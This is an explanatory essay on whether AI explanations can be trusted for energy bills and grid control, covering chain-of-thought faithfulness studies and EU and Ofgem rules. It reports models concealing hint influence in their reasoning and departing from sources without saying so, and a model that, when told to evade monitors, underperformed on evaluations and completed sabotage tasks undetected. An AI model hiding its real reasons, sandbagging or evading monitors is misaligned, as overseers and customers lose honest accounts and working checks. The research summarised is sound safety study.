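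A consumer chatbot can tell a customer why her bill rose without calculating the cause. In winter, it is likely to say "Your bill rose mainly because of the colder weather," whatever her account shows. If she asks how it reached that conclusion, it generates that answer in the same way. One study that Zhang and colleagues reviewed found that people mostly use interactive explanations to clarify something or to simulate a change. A chatbot is good at clarifying, but she would need a calculation to see what her bill would have been at the old price.

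Some chatbots link to their sources, but a link doesn't prove that the answer came from the linked document. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies models that depart from source documents they are supposed to follow. Given sources with an opposing view, a version of Claude argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it in 65.1% of its reasoning. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81.3% of cases. These aren't the newest models, and a gas bill is less controversial than the topics that seem to have caused most of the failures. But customers tend to ask about records that look wrong, such as a bill that has tripled, and it would be worth testing whether a chatbot reports those faithfully.

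Some consumer chatbots show their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, which is text the model writes before its answer. This text may contain the real reasons for the answer, but nothing in the way a model generates text guarantees that it does, even though it looks like a record of how the model decided.

### Experiments with planted hints

To test whether a model's reasoning shows what influenced its answer, researchers ask it the same multiple-choice question twice. The second time, they add a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

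Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, ran the best-known version of this test in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. The unfaithful reasoning was longer than the faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation was not a sign of honesty. In a related test, models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

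Young repeated the design with 12 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The five kinds that added text to the question changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, with no strong link to the size of the model. It also depended on the hint:

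| Planted hint | Changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data label marks this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

In about one in ten runs with these hints, the hint changed the answer but wasn't acknowledged in the reasoning.

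These percentages depend heavily on how researchers define an acknowledgement. Young mainly used another language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A looser method, which counted certain key phrases as acknowledgement, gave 82.6% overall and raised the figure for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. So the reasoning usually included a mention of the professor, but often no acknowledgement that the professor's opinion had determined the answer. Nobody labelled a sample by hand to check which method was more accurate. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the 2025 figure, perhaps because his hints were more explicit. A few answers may also have switched by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge.

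The two hints that models acknowledged least have close equivalents in a control room. A language-model assistant may have access to the shift log, which records that the previous shift opened line A in a similar situation, or the operator may mention that a senior colleague favours opening it. Either could influence the assistant's suggestion without appearing in its reasons. If operators record their own view before they see the AI's advice, the software should keep that view out of the assistant's input. Otherwise the assistant may simply agree, and the operator will mistake this for a second opinion. (Nobody seems to have run the hint experiments on grid questions, so this is a reason for caution and not a measured risk.)

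### What the customer doesn't see

Customers often see only the final answer, which in these experiments was much less informative than the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning, compared with 28.6% of their answers. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 93% of its reasoning and none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same data, found that reasoning and answer diverged in 55.4% of 10,506 cases. Young calls this suppression, but brevity may explain part of the gap, since the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer.

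Whether users can see a model's reasoning affects which model a company should choose. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the most faithful reasoning of the 12 models, but its reasoning and answers diverged in 92.5% of cases. An engineer who can read the reasoning might reasonably prefer this model, while a customer who sees only the answer gets no benefit from its faithful reasoning.

Other researchers test whether a model's written reasoning matches how it reached its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) plants errors in the written reasoning and checks whether the rest of the text follows them. If the model gets the right answer anyway, it wasn't relying on what it wrote. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate the model's internal activity into words at each step and train a classifier to recognise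 where the stated reasoning departs from it. Their method is closer to what an engineer would want, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a supplier that rents a model through an online service usually doesn't have.

### GPT-6 Astra

Newer models do not necessarily give more reliable reasons. In two of the model families that Young tested, the newer model did better, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This means that someone who reads Astra's reasoning is less able to detect what the model is doing. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes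 completed sabotage tasks undetected. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests where it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in its other evaluations. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. A billing chatbot has little reason to sabotage anything, so the results don't show that customers will get worse answers. A more practical concern is that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, a change OpenAI didn't intend, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). A company that stores an assistant's written reasoning as its explanation could therefore have less to store after an update.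 The assistant's calls to engineering software, with their inputs and results, are a safer record.

### Who the law says should get an explanation

European law sets different requirements for the two cases. *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025) quotes the EU AI Act's definition of transparency, which combines traceability and explainability with three kinds of information: notice to people that they are dealing with an AI system, the system's capabilities and limits for the deployer, and information for affected people about their rights. A chatbot customer is mainly owed the notice, while a grid company, as deployer, is owed the information about capabilities and limits and will also have to keep logs if its system is high-risk.

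The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that providers must design chatbots, AI agents and avatars so that people know they are interacting with AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). An energy supplier that offers a chatbot under its own name may count as the provider. Telling a customer that she is talking to AI gives her a reason to check the answer or ask for a person, though it doesn't help her understand her bill.

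Article 50 matters much less in a control room. *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, quotes the article's exception for cases where the use of AI would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". That probably describes an operator trained on the assistant. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, a legal commentary, also reads the article as excluding machines that communicate only with each other in a closed industrial setting. An optimiser that sends set-points directly to a controller would then be exempt from the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI, although it needs more supervision than one that advises a person.

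The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in certain decisions and the main elements of those decisions. The right applies when a deployer makes a decision on the basis of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. But the article excludes systems listed under point 2 of the annex, which Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* describes as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

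If the operator opens line A on the adviser's recommendation, and line B then fails and part of the city loses power, residents can't use Article 86 to ask why. This is true whether or not the adviser is a safety component, which is a difficult question. If it is one, Article 86 excludes it, and if it isn't, the annex's entry for energy supply doesn't cover it.

A resident can do little with an explanation of one switching decision, and a public inquiry with access to the full record would serve all residents better. But inquiries usually follow only large blackouts. After a small one, residents depend on what the company chooses to publish.

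The customer with the higher bill probably can't use Article 86 either, because a chatbot that explains a bill isn't deciding anything about her. If the supplier used AI to refuse her a payment plan, she might have a stronger case under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. AlgoSoc argues that the AI Act's right to an explanation matters only where the GDPR doesn't give one.

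### Ofgem's two lists

In Britain, Ofgem gives separate examples for AI in consumer interactions and in cyber-physical systems, where software controls equipment. The consumer example is an assistant that summarises a customer's history for a service agent. Inaccurate or irrelevant information could lead the company to treat the customer unfairly. Ofgem's suggestions include explainability in proportion to the risk, clear communication that the company is using AI, training for agents to spot unfair treatment, and redress for the customer.

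Ofgem's examples of cyber-physical systems include automatic battery control and drones that inspect equipment. Ofgem warns of collisions with infrastructure and shutdowns that cascade through the system. It suggests using functional safety measures and guardrails that keep the system in a safe state, considering how a failure would affect the wider system, and training operators to recognise a malfunction and intervene.

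The second list doesn't mention explanations. Ofgem says its lists aren't exhaustive, and elsewhere it asks for explanations of AI's influence on grid management. Still, the difference makes sense. When a battery starts discharging at the wrong moment, a guardrail stops it whatever the cause, and engineers can work out the cause later. A customer who believes she has been overcharged needs to know why to decide whether to complain.

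### Where the contrast breaks down

Many industrial AI models are neural networks, as chatbots are, and nobody can tell from the weights why they made a recommendation. Feature attributions can also mislead as badly as a chatbot's words. For example, adding a temperature probe can change which reading appears most important. Without the simulation, an operator who reads "opening A brings C to 93%" would have little evidence that it is true.

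A supplier can also make its chatbot much easier to check. As in the Greek control-room assistant, conventional software can calculate the figures and insert them, so that the customer reads "£26 of the increase comes from higher usage and £7 from the higher price". This calculation is exact because the supplier wrote the tariff, whereas even a good simulation of the grid gives the operator only an approximation.

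The explanation can still rest on wrong data. Suppose the 400 kWh was an estimate, and the customer's meter shows that she used only 310. The chatbot's figures explain the bill correctly, but the bill is £24.30 too high. An otherwise perfect grid simulation has the same kind of error if someone has marked an open breaker as closed. The customer can find the billing error by reading her meter, which measures her usage independently. An engineer with a pump alert has less to check against, because there is no tariff or simulator behind the estimated risk.

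Most of the difference therefore seems to lie in what surrounds the model. Ofgem similarly expects reliability to come largely from the wider system, because the reliability of an AI component is hard to establish. A company could use the same language model for customers and operators. Whether its answers deserved trust would depend on the measurements and calculations available to check them, and on whether the reader knew how to use that evidence.

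The readers of these explanations differ more than the measurements do. Zech and colleagues recommend technical explanations for the facility managers who run a building, and simple dashboards and plain-language summaries for the people who work in it. A customer needs to know that the 400 kWh figure was an estimate and how to send in a reading, but she doesn't need to know about Shapley values.

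Part of the difference lies in the model. Software calculates a feature attribution from the model's outputs by a fixed procedure. The result can mislead, but an engineer can repeat the calculation and find out why. No such procedure connects a chatbot's stated reasons to what produced its answer. This matters most for questions about the model itself, such as why an assistant keeps recommending the battery. For questions about a bill or a power line, the company can take the reasons from the billing software or the solver instead.

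A supplier can test whether its chatbot's explanations come from the customer's account, much as an engineer tests an attribution by planting a fault. In a copy of the account, the supplier can keep her usage at 300 kWh and raise only the price, which takes the bill from £90 to £96. If the chatbot still gives the cold weather as a reason for the increase, the supplier knows that its explanations don't come from the account.
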